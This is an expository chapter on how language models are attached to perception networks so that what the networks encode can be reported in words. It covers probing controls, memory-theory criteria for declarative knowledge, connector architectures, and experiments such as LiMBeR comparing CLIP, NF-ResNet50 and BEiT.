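# Language interfaces to perception networks: making implicit representations reportable in words

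## What does verbal access to a perception network mean?

Verbal access to a perception network means that a user can get words whose content depends on what the network has computed. A perception network is a neural network that turns an image, a sound or some other signal into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Image search and speech recognition both use such networks. The vectors guide what the system does next, but a person who looks at them sees only numbers. Researchers have therefore connected perception networks to language models, the programs behind chatbots, so that a user can ask in ordinary English what a picture shows and get a sentence back.

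It is difficult to show that an answer depends on the perception network. A language model trained on a great deal of text about birds, streets and kitchens can produce a plausible caption with very little information from the picture, so a fluent answer is weak evidence about the perception network.

### What the two networks compute

A perception network receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. The grid then passes through a stack of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the incoming vector h by a table of weights W, adds a constant vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function g, such as one that sets every negative value to zero. The layer's output is h′ = g(Wh + b).

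A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input. They change with every photograph, while the weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, maps an old philosophical distinction onto this one. A judgment that is active at a given moment would be in the activations, and a belief that is held but not currently in use would be in the weights.

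Training adjusts a network's weights over very many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that the weights of individual nodes generally do not correspond one-to-one to rules, because such networks spread what they have learned over many nodes. An engineer therefore cannot look inside a bird classifier and find a rule about bills.

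A language model is built from similar parts. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and tokens with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an ordinary layer of the kind described above. Finally, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Budding's example, a trained model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns "Paris" a high probability. The program builds sentences by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the computation again.

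After the embedding layer, a language model processes only vectors, and those vectors don't have to come from words. A small trained component called a connector can convert the perception network's vectors to the right size and place them in the input next to the user's question. A perception network used this way is called an encoder.

### Reading a vector with a probe

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding out what information a vector contains. Researchers run thousands of labelled photographs through the network with its weights frozen, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier on them. In Chalmers's example, the classifier has to distinguish activations caused by cat pictures from those caused by other pictures. It computes softmax(Ah + b), which takes a weighted sum of the activations h for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities.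 If the classifier labels new photographs correctly, the layer carries information about cats in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The probe is itself a trained model, however, so it might be computing the answer rather than reading it from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation has lost no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Even raw pixels contain a bird's species in the sense that such a probe could learn to predict it from them.

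Their remedy was the control task. They worked with text, training probes to recover the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control they drew a random tag, out of 45, for every distinct word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo's vectors have no reason to reflect such an invented scheme. A probe that gets it right must have identified the word and memorised its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

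selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one could have learned almost any list of tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, its score on random tags fell to 80.6, while its score on real ones barely changed. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer was ahead on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second was ahead on selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0, possibly because the word's identity is easier to extract from the first.

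The same control can be used with pictures. Suppose a probe sorts photographs into wading birds and other birds. The control assigns each species an arbitrary "yes" or "no" label and uses that label for every photograph of the species. If the probe does as well with the arbitrary labels as with the real ones, the layer tells species apart, but the result is no reason to think that it represents "wading bird" as a category.

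A cruder control shuffles the labels across the examples, which breaks every link between input and label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on networks trained on small formal tasks. On a task built from nested brackets, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 24.15 and 24.32 per cent, against a baseline of 24.23 for guessing from position alone, while probes trained on the true labels reached 100. A shuffled control that scored well above its baseline would point to a fault in the experiment, such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test sets.

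Both versions have flaws. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks wrongly assume the probed representation contains nothing that helps with the random labels. Its own method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control score can therefore reflect the model as well as the probe. The objection matters here because a language model attached to an image encoder is far larger than any probe in these experiments and has already learned facts of its own.

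### Encoded, used, reported

The spoon-billed sandpiper is a critically endangered wading bird. Outside the breeding season, it looks much like several more common species, such as the red-necked stint, except for the flattened tip of its bill. Suppose a conservation group has a camera on a mudflat, a perception network processes the frames, and one frame shows a spoon-billed sandpiper.

The species is *encoded* if a properly controlled probe can recover it from the network's activations. It is *used* if it affects the network's output. It is *reported* if the system can put it into words.

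The first two conditions follow a division that Chalmers finds in philosophical theories of what a mental state represents. Information principles explain what a state represents by what in the world causes it, and use principles explain it by what the state goes on to cause. Information principles seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and theorists increasingly appeal to both kinds.

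A network can encode information without using it. Suppose a camera uses a network only to save any frame with a bird in it. If the network was first trained on a broad collection of pictures, its middle layers may well represent species differently, and a probe could then tell the species apart, even though the last layer ignores the difference. To check whether the network uses this information, a researcher has to change the activations so that the probe now reads "red-necked stint", leave everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. In this example, the camera saves the frame either way.

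An intervention did change the output of a network trained to play the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Chalmers recounts, trained the network and found that probes could recover from its activations which tiles lay on which squares. They then changed the activations that represented a black tile on e4 to represent a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Chalmers remarks of probing in general that correlations are easy to find, and an intervention like this is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information a probe recovers.

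A null result is weaker evidence, because the network may encode the species in several places and the researcher may have changed only one. *Refit the Probe* similarly argues that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether the network needs the information. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the network may store something useful in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

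A correct answer does not show which information the network used to produce it. Budding retells the story of an image classifier that labelled horses correctly by relying on a watermark, which appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the watermark did not lower its test scores. A network that sends the right alert for the sandpiper might likewise be responding to the mudflat.

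A network can use information without being able to report it in words. Suppose the group now retrains the network to send an alert only for protected species. The intervention that previously had no effect now suppresses the alert, so the network is using information about the species. But it outputs only yes or no, and the group can't ask it what prompted the alert. Even with a language model attached, the answer may be "a small brown bird on mud", which leaves out the species, perhaps because the connector passes on too little information or perhaps because the species' name was rare in the language model's training text. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a similar gap in people who use a concept competently but can't state the rules for its use. He compares them to villagers who never get lost in their home parish but could neither draw nor follow a map of it.

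Conversely, a report can be correct even when the perception network has not encoded what it describes. For example, a user asks which endangered wader is in a picture, and the language model gives the most likely name based on the question. The name is correct, but the model would have given the same one for a photograph of another wader, such as a stint.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Whether a perception network knows anything depends on the kind of knowledge meant. Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, as a birdwatcher knows that a bird is a spoon-billed sandpiper, from knowing how to do something. As *Knowing How* (2001) summarises his account, knowing how is an ability made up of dispositions, while knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. Ryle rejected the view that knowing how reduces to knowing that, which he called the intellectualist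 legend. Philosophers still debate that view.

Psychologists adopted the distinction to study memory, calling knowing that "declarative" and knowing how "procedural". Cohen and Squire (1980) explicitly appealed to Ryle. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes their experiment, in which eight patients with memory disorders and six controls read aloud cards with three nouns in mirror writing. They read five blocks of ten cards on each of three days and one more block 13 weeks later. Half of the items recurred throughout and half were new. Everyone got faster on both the new and the repeated items. The patients could not have read new words faster by remembering them, so they had acquired a skill.

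According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes*, researchers later reserved "procedural" for habits and skills, and moved conditioning and priming (the effect of an earlier stimulus on the response to a later one) into a wider class called nondeclarative.

Skill and factual knowledge may also be less separate than textbooks suggest. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* revisits the patient H.M., who got better at tracing a star in a mirror even though each day he had forgotten ever doing it. It points out that he received explicit verbal instructions every time, so he had facts to use for as long as he could remember them.

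An implicit representation, as the term is used here, is information in a network's activations that affects its behaviour without being stated in any readable form. Memory researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" almost interchangeably with "declarative" and "nondeclarative", as *Unconscious knowledge* notes, and usually tell them apart by conscious access, which is no help with a neural network. "Tacit" knowledge is a narrower notion than implicit representation, and Budding takes it from the philosopher Martin Davies (1990). It lies between explicit knowledge, such as a stored statement that a program looks up, and mere conformity to a rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs conforms equally well to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils if both fit the pictures. It has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single internal mechanism handles all the cases the rule covers, so that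 intervening on the mechanism changes all of them together.

### Four working criteria

Calling what a network holds "declarative-style" knowledge requires a standard. The following chapters use the four working criteria below, which come from the memory literature and the philosophy just described. These criteria are not an agreed standard in any field.

1. It has propositional content, meaning that it can be true or false of the scene.
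2. It yields answers to questions that nobody fixed in training.
3. It combines with other knowledge to give conclusions that neither would give alone.
4. It belongs to the perception network, and not only to the language model that describes it.

The first follows memory researchers' usage. *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* describes declarative memory as a model of the world that is either true or false, and nondeclarative memory as neither. A label alone does not meet this criterion. Chalmers distinguishes the concept *cat* from the proposition that the cat sat on the mat, and most probes detect only concepts. If a frame shows a sandpiper on the left and a stint on the right, a vector that registers only "sandpiper, stint, left, right" does not specify which bird is where. The format need not resemble a sentence, though, since a map can also be true or false.

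The second and third criteria concern flexibility. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* describes declarative memory as flexible, relational and able to guide behaviour in new situations, whereas procedural memory is revealed only by a change in behaviour. For the bird, the second criterion would mean that a network trained on species names alone also supports an answer about which way the bird is facing. The third would mean that the identification can be combined with a fact about the species, such as its breeding grounds, to infer where the photograph could have been taken. Budding reports a related contrast from the philosophical literature between tacit knowledge, which is mostly used in specific circumstances, and beliefs, which are used in a much wider range.

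The fourth criterion has no counterpart in the memory literature because a patient who describes her memories is one person, while a perception network and the language model attached to it are two systems with separate training histories. The practical test is to ask the same question while changing the activations. If the answer stays the same when the activations stop encoding a sandpiper, it did not come from the activations.

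This last criterion is in tension with the two before it. Language models are good at answering open-ended questions and combining facts, so a system can easily satisfy the second and third criteria with its language model alone. The facts about breeding grounds would normally come from the language model anyway. The perception network has to contribute the part of the answer that depends on this particular photograph.

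The list deliberately omits expressibility in words. If that were a criterion, attaching a language model would settle the question by definition, and a network without one would fail no matter what it encoded. Philosophers also dispute whether propositional knowledge must be expressible in words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts. People say, for example, that a dog knows its owner is arriving.

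## How is a language model connected to a perception network?

The connector determines how much of what the perception network has computed reaches the language model. Some connectors pass on a separate vector for each patch of a picture, while others pass on a single vector for the whole picture. Connectors range in size from one matrix to billions of weights.

### Early systems

An early connector was a table of probabilities. Kopp's program in *A Neural Network for Spatial Relations* (1994) learned phrases such as "right of" from simple scenes of 64 by 64 pixels. It moved a window of 5 by 5 pixels from object to object. One network classified the shape in the window, and a fixed classifier labeled each movement as one of four directions or no movement. The program aligned the resulting sequences, such as "dog, left, cat", with typed strings such as "DOG RIGHT_OF CAT". Training updated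 the table, which stored the probability of each word given each shape or movement. Anyone could read the table, but it covered only a short list of shapes and five types of movement.

Modern connectors feed vectors directly into a language model. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Frozen that does this. An image network produced one vector per picture, and a linear map turned it into two vectors of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. Training on about three million captioned pictures adjusted the image network and the linear map but left the language model's 7 billion weights unchanged.

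The name is a little misleading, because the image network was not frozen. It started from random weights and learned its whole representation through captioning, so the system's captions can't show what an independently trained perception network contains. Most of the later systems described here start with a trained encoder and freeze it.

### From picture to caption

The basic steps are the same in many of these systems. The encoder produces vectors v₁, …, vₘ, usually one per patch of the picture. The connector, written proj, converts each one to the width of a word embedding:

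pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

The results are visual tokens. They take the places of word embeddings but match no word, which makes them a soft prompt. During training, the system puts them in front of the embeddings of the caption's words, c₁ to cₗ, and the language model receives one joined sequence:

p₁, …, pₖ, c₁, …, cₗ

If the connector handles each patch separately, k equals m. Other connectors produce fewer visual tokens than there are patches.

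Training then makes the correct caption more probable. Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, use the standard captioning loss, which for one picture is

L = − Σⱼ log Pr(cⱼ | p₁, …, pₖ, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the next word in a caption is "sandpiper". The word adds 3.9 to the loss if the language model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The training program calculates backwards through the language model to find how the loss would change with each trainable weight, then adjusts the connector to reduce the loss. The language model's weights can stay fixed.

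Passing on information about a picture lowers this loss only if the information helps to predict the caption. Frozen and ClipCap both used Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures whose captions replace people's names with general words such as "politician". A connector trained on these captions therefore doesn't lower its loss by passing on who is in a picture, even if the encoder's vectors distinguish the people. The same would be true of a wader's species if every caption used only the word "bird".

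### Linear projections and perceptrons

The simplest connector is a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used one in LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. Its encoder is CLIP, whose developers trained it on more than 400 million pictures and descriptions so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. The connector computes

proj(vᵢ) = W vᵢ

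with the same W for every patch.

The version of CLIP in the later LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts each picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. *X-LLaVA* (2024) notes that the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A matrix that maps them to a language model with embeddings of width 4,096 has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights. If the user's question takes up 20 tokens, the language model receives 596 vectors, 576 of them from the picture.

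The visual tokens are four times as wide as the encoder's vectors, but they contain no more information. Every output of W lies in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. If W has rank 1,024, the encoder's vectors can be recovered exactly from the visual tokens.

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains only W, on 595,000 captioned pictures. The second trains W and the language model, on 158,000 examples of questions, answers and descriptions. The encoder stays frozen in both.

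A linear connector can also start from one vector for the whole picture. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2023) introduces FROMAGe, which maps one CLIP vector to one visual token. CLIP and the language model stay frozen. Training changes only three linear maps and the embedding of one added token, which the system uses to retrieve pictures. This training takes a day on one graphics processor. To make the model rely on the right picture, Koh and colleagues joined two unrelated captioned pictures into one training sequence about half the time.

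In LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a multilayer perceptron, which is a small network of ordinary layers. Theirs has two:

proj(vᵢ) = W₂ g(W₁vᵢ + b₁) + b₂

Here g is GELU, a smooth function that pushes large negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. If the middle layer is also 4,096 wide, W₁ and W₂ together have 20,971,520 weights, five times as many as the single matrix. The perceptron still processes each patch separately. It improved scores only slightly, from 46.8 to 47.3 on GQA, a test of short questions about pictures, and from 26.3 to 27.8 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation.

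### Mapping transformers and learned queries

A mapping transformer combines information from different parts of its input before producing any visual tokens. The one in ClipCap takes a single CLIP vector for the whole picture and a set of vectors that it learns in training and reuses for every picture. Attention layers mix the two, and the outputs become the prefix for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Mokady and colleagues recommend this connector when GPT-2 stays frozen, and use a simple perceptron when training also adjusts GPT-2.

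*MAPL* (Mañas, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses a much smaller connector, which is the only part that is trained. It has 3.4 million weights, against 43 million in ClipCap's. The encoder produces 257 vectors of width 1,024, one for each of 256 patches and one for the whole picture. A linear layer in the connector shrinks each vector to width 256. A four-layer transformer then combines them with 32 learned constants, and only the 32 outputs at the positions of those constants are passed on. A second linear layer widens these to 4,096 for the language model.

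*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) handles the same problem with a connector called the Q-Former, which has 32 learned query vectors that are the same for every image. Through cross-attention, each query assigns a weight to every patch vector from the encoder and receives their weighted sum, so patches with weights near zero contribute almost nothing to that query.

The Q-Former has 188 million weights and is trained in two stages. In the first stage, before it is connected to the language model, it learns from pictures with text to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors, to generate a text from the queries' outputs, and to judge whether a picture and a text belong together. In the second stage, a linear layer converts the 32 outputs to the language model's width, and the usual captioning loss trains the connector. Both large networks stay frozen. Li and colleagues describe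 the Q-Former as an information bottleneck that passes on what is useful for text and removes the rest.

### Cross-attention inside the language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, let the language model draw on the picture at many depths instead of putting visual tokens into its input. First, a resampler with learned queries reduces the encoder's output to 64 visual tokens, however large the picture or however long the video. New cross-attention layers between the language model's existing blocks then use these tokens. For a text position with activations hᵢ, such a layer computes

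CrossAttn(hᵢ) = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ W_V vⱼ

where the vⱼ are now the resampler's tokens and the weights βᵢⱼ depend on how well each token matches hᵢ. The words read so far therefore affect which visual information the layer collects. After the word "bill", for instance, it could draw on different tokens than after "mud".

Adding untrained layers to a finished language model would normally ruin its output. Flamingo avoids this with a gate:

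h′ᵢ = hᵢ + tanh(α) CrossAttn(hᵢ)

Each new layer has its own α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers initially add nothing and the system behaves exactly like the original language model. Training then moves α away from zero, and the picture begins to affect the output. The original language model and the encoder stay frozen.

The resampler and the new layers are large, though. The biggest Flamingo model has 80 billion weights, of which 10.2 billion are trainable, about three thousand times as many as in MAPL. They were trained on more than two billion captioned pictures, as well as videos and some 43 million web pages, so they could have learned a good deal about the world themselves.

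| System | Connector | Visual tokens per picture | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Linear map | 2 | Encoder, connector | Language model |
| FROMAGe | Linear map | 1 | Linear maps, one token embedding | Encoder, language model |
| LLaVA | Linear map | One per patch | Connector, then also the language model | Encoder |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer perceptron | 576 | Connector, then also the language model | Encoder |
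| ClipCap (transformer version) | Mapping transformer | A fixed number k | Connector | Encoder, language model |
| MAPL | Mapping transformer | 32 | Connector | Encoder, language model |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 32 | Connector | Encoder, language model |
| Flamingo | Resampler, gated cross-attention | 64 | Resampler, new layers | Encoder, original language model |

### What a connector can lose

A single matrix can preserve all the information in the encoder's vectors, but the language model can't necessarily use it. The information may lie in directions that have little effect on a model trained on text. A perceptron can rearrange the information into a more usable form, but it can also map two different vectors to nearly the same visual token, for example if the captions never distinguish a sandpiper from a stint. Both the matrix and the perceptron keep a separate token for each patch.

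Compressing an image to a few dozen tokens risks losing more information. BLIP-2 reduces 263,168 numbers (257 × 1,024) to 24,576 (32 × 768), a factor of almost 11. MAPL's 32 outputs have only 256 numbers each before the last layer widens them, so the whole image passes through 8,192 numbers. These counts are a crude measure of what is lost, since a few thousand numbers could still identify a species. The bigger concern is which information the connector is trained to keep.

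If the sandpiper's flattened bill tip falls within a single patch out of 576, LLaVA-1.5 passes on a token for that patch. A Q-Former includes the patch only as part of 32 weighted sums, and training on captions about small birds on mud does little to make it weight the bill tip heavily. Exact positions and counts may be lost for the same reason. Compression does reduce the compute needed to run the system, because the language model's attention layers process far fewer vectors.

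Experiments have produced conflicting results about which approach gives better answers. Alayrac and colleagues found that their resampler outperformed a perceptron and a plain transformer. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024) reports that a perceptron outperformed a Q-Former when both were trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. The amount of training data may explain the conflict. BLIP-2's Q-Former was trained on 129 million pictures and Flamingo's resampler on billions, whereas LLaVA-1.5's first stage uses 558,000. A connector that has to learn which parts of a picture to keep probably needs more examples than one that keeps every patch. The two comparisons also used different language models and ways of feeding in the picture, so they don't isolate the connector's effect.

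### Better answers or clearer attribution

Suppose a single matrix connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, and the system reliably tells sandpipers from stints when the question is always the same. The language model has never been trained on pictures, and the matrix can only apply one fixed linear map to the encoder's vector for each patch. So these vectors must already separate the species in a fairly accessible form.

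A larger connector weakens this inference because, like Hewitt and Liang's larger probe, it may compute the answer itself. Tuning the language model weakens it further, because the language model can then itself learn to recognise things in the visual tokens. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) uses a single linear map between frozen networks partly because other arrangements are harder to interpret.

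If the simple system confuses the two birds, the encoder may still separate them, but in a way that one matrix can't make usable. ClipCap's results on COCO, a standard captioning test, show how large this effect can be. The scores below use CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to informative words.

| Connector | GPT-2 frozen | GPT-2 tuned |
|---|---|---|
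| Perceptron | 92.38 | 108.35 |
| Mapping transformer | 113.08 | 109.83 |

All four versions use the same frozen CLIP encoder. The difference of more than 20 points between the two frozen versions comes entirely from the connector, so someone who tested only the weaker version would have underestimated what the encoder's vectors contain.

Joint tuning doesn't always improve answers, either. It helped the perceptron in this table but slightly hurt the mapping transformer. In the Frozen experiments, tuning the language model as well lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures, from 29.5 to 24.0 per cent. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute the drop to the small amount of captioned data compared with the text the language model first learned from. On Conceptual Captions, however, ClipCap's tuned version scored 87.26 and its frozen one 71.82. Tuning seems to help when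 the connector is weak or when the captions have a distinctive style that a frozen language model can't easily learn.

Visual tokens can steer the language model as well as give it information about the picture. Mokady and colleagues say their learned constants help adapt the frozen GPT-2 to the new captions. When they looked for the words closest to the resulting prefix vectors, they found no readable text. These vectors steer GPT-2 towards the right sort of caption, but a person inspecting them can't tell which part describes the picture.

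InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, has a related problem. Its second round of training adjusts the Q-Former but not the language model. Liu and colleagues argue that the visual tokens then have to control the answer's length, and that the Q-Former may be too small to do this well. In one example, a user asks for a detailed explanation of whether a picture is unusual, and InstructBLIP answers only "yes". A short answer from such a system may reflect what the Q-Former learned about answer length, even when the encoder's vectors contain much more information.

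The language model alone can account for much of a system's score. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a version of Frozen on blacked-out pictures, and it still scored 26.2 per cent on VQAv2, only 3.3 points below the version trained on real ones. Mañas and colleagues ran the same check on MAPL. Without pictures, it scored 20.6 per cent with no worked examples in the prompt and 35.0 per cent with four, which is higher than the 33.5 per cent it scored with pictures but no examples. The examples must have helped by indicating likely answers or their format, since the blind version had no information about the pictures.

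LLaVA's second training stage adds another source of content. To produce the 158,000 training examples, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates for each picture, but not the picture itself. GPT-4 had to answer as if it could see the picture, and nearly half of the examples called for reasoning beyond the visible content. A language model tuned on these answers may learn to add plausible details in the same way. Replacing LLaVA-1.5's language model with one almost twice as large raised its MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 36.1 without any change to the encoder, so a conversation score is a poor measure of the encoder alone.

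### Connectors in 2026

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, Vo (2026) describes visual tokens in the input and cross-attention inside the language model as two established patterns, and notes that many recent models combine them. Vo thinks the choice often depends on practical limits such as memory, input length and how much of the language model a developer may change, and does not list ease of interpretation as a factor.

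*LoopVL* (September 2026) begins with much the same training stage as LLaVA. This stage trains only the connector, using about 559,000 captioned pictures, and keeps the encoder and language model frozen. Each picture gets between 256 and 1,024 visual tokens, rather than being compressed to a few dozen vectors. Before the main training run, the developers replaced the pictures and compared the answers to check that the connector was passing on information about the picture. This test can show that the picture affects the answers, but not which of its details the connector passes on.

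The connector usually takes vectors from one layer near the end of the encoder. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) proposes taking them from every fourth of CLIP's 24 layers and feeding them into the language model. Details that the later layers discard, such as fine texture, could then still affect the answer. But a correct answer is no longer evidence of which layer supplied the information, and the experiment on LLaVA-1.5 also tuned the entire model on about 1.4 million examples.

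A model can also do without a separate encoder and use a linear layer to map the 588 colour values of each patch directly to a vector as wide as a word embedding. For a width of 4,096, this takes 588 × 4,096 = 2,408,448 weights, fewer than LLaVA's matrix has. Colour values alone don't separate a sandpiper from a stint in any simple way, so the language model's own layers have to be trained to tell them apart. The fourth criterion, that the knowledge belongs to the perception network, then becomes hard to apply, because the same weights process both images and text. Researchers could still test whether particular layers or activations carry the visual information, but they couldn't use a frozen encoder to separate what the model perceives from what it has learned from text.

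## What can be said from a network trained without words?

CLIP learned from captions, so it is not very surprising that a language model can describe pictures from CLIP's vectors. An encoder trained on pictures alone is a harder case, because nothing in its training encouraged it to group pictures the way English nouns do. Any match between its vectors and a language model's must come from something else. Merullo and colleagues tested how much of a picture a language model can describe from such an encoder's vectors when a single matrix connects the two models.

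### One matrix, three encoders

The method is called LiMBeR, short for Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces. Its language model is GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and was trained only on text. LiMBeR's training changes only the linear layer between the image encoder and GPT-J, over 15,000 steps of 2,048 captioned pictures each, or roughly ten passes through Conceptual Captions. The hypothesis was that the two networks represent concepts in the same way up to a linear map, in which case a linear layer should be enough for captioning.

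The three encoders differ in how much language went into their training. BEiT learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures, without labels or text. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection whose labels come from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. CLIP learned from full captions. Merullo and colleagues describe this as increasing linguistic supervision, which slightly overstates the role of language in NF-ResNet50's training. That network received only the information about which pictures people had put in the same class, not the names of the classes.

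The controls were BEiT and NF-ResNet50 with random weights, and a version of BEiT with extra training on category labels. The table gives the main results. CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to measure how well a caption fits a picture, so a caption that calls a pool a lake gets some credit, whereas it gets little under CIDEr. The last two columns show percentage accuracy on VQAv2 with zero and four worked examples in the prompt.

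| Encoder | Learned from | CIDEr (COCO) | CLIPScore (COCO) | VQAv2, 0 examples | VQAv2, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| BEiT, tuned on labels | Pictures, then categories | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50 | Categories | 36.2 | 68.9 | 27.6 | 39.2 |
| BEiT | Pictures | 22.3 | 63.6 | 24.9 | 31.7 |
| BEiT, random weights | Nothing | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
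| NF-ResNet50, random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 49.5 | 25.3 | 37.4 |
| None (GPT-J alone) | – | – | – | 20.6 | 37.0 |

BEiT's captions are far better than those from random weights, so a network trained without words does pass on something that GPT-J can use. BEiT closes about a third of the gap between its random version and CLIP on CIDEr, and a little over half on CLIPScore. We would expect this difference between the metrics if many of BEiT's captions were wrong in detail but roughly on topic.

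The most informative comparison is between the two trained versions of BEiT. They share an architecture and produce the same number of visual tokens, but training on labels raised CIDEr from 22.3 to 51.0. On NoCaps, another captioning test, the tuned version beat CLIP, 45.3 to 43.9. Category labels alone therefore gave BEiT most of what CLIP got from captions. The untuned version apparently did worse because nothing in its training pushed it to separate pictures the way words do.

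Training more of the system helped little. Merullo and colleagues trained their own copy of MAGMA, which uses the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J but also tunes the encoder and adds small trainable layers to the language model. It scored lower than the single matrix on CIDEr (47.5 against 54.9) and slightly higher on VQAv2 with four examples (41.5 against 40.3).

### Answers worse than guessing

BEiT looks much worse on question answering than on captioning. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 31.7 per cent of questions correctly with BEiT's visual tokens and 37.0 per cent with no picture. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEiT's vectors don't encode visual information in a way that corresponds well to words for categories.

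Their breakdown by question type suggests that this is only part of the explanation:

| Question begins | GPT-J alone | BEiT | NF-ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What sport is" | 22.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| "What room is" | 15.0 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| "What animal is" | 10.2 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| "How many" | 33.6 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |

BEiT's tokens raised scores on questions about sports, rooms and animals, but lowered them sharply on counting, the largest group, with more than 20,000 questions. CLIP's tokens also lowered the counting score. Guesses often succeed on counting questions, since small numbers are usually right, and the visual tokens may have disrupted the guessing. A prompt with four examples and the picture in question contains 980 BEiT tokens (196 per picture), 720 CLIP tokens or 10 NF-ResNet50 tokens. Of the three encoders, only NF-ResNet50 didn't fall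 below the blind score on counting. This explanation is a guess from the pattern, but it means that the 31.7 per cent probably understates what BEiT passes on.

When no examples were given, visual tokens from a randomly initialised NF-ResNet50 raised accuracy from the blind model's 20.6 per cent to 25.3 per cent, slightly above BEiT's 24.9. A gain of that size over the blind model is therefore weak evidence of what the encoder has learned.

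### The wrong animal

Merullo and colleagues looked at GPT-J's mistakes to find out what sort of information BEiT was passing to it. They first checked the 50 most common nouns in COCO captions. GPT-J produced the right noun less often from BEiT than from the other two encoders, but it often produced a related one, such as another vehicle in place of "bus".

They then captioned about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The collection, Animals with Attributes 2, also lists which of 85 properties each kind has, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle. A caption counted as correct if it named the animal.

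For wrong captions, one measure was Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how close two words are in WordNet's hierarchy. If c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, then

similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

Two animals at depth 14 whose nearest shared category is at depth 11 score 22/28, or 0.79. A second measure is the share of properties that each kind of animal has in common with the animal it was most often mistaken for. The third, average precision, compares the properties of the animals a caption mentions with those of the true animal. It is 1 if every property the true animal has ranks above every property it lacks.

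| Source of the animal named | Correct name | Wu-Palmer, mistakes | Property overlap, mistakes | Property precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| NF-ResNet50 | 43% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| BEiT | 13% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | 0.4% | 0.64 | – | 0.74 |
| Animals chosen at random | – | 0.76 | – | 0.71 |

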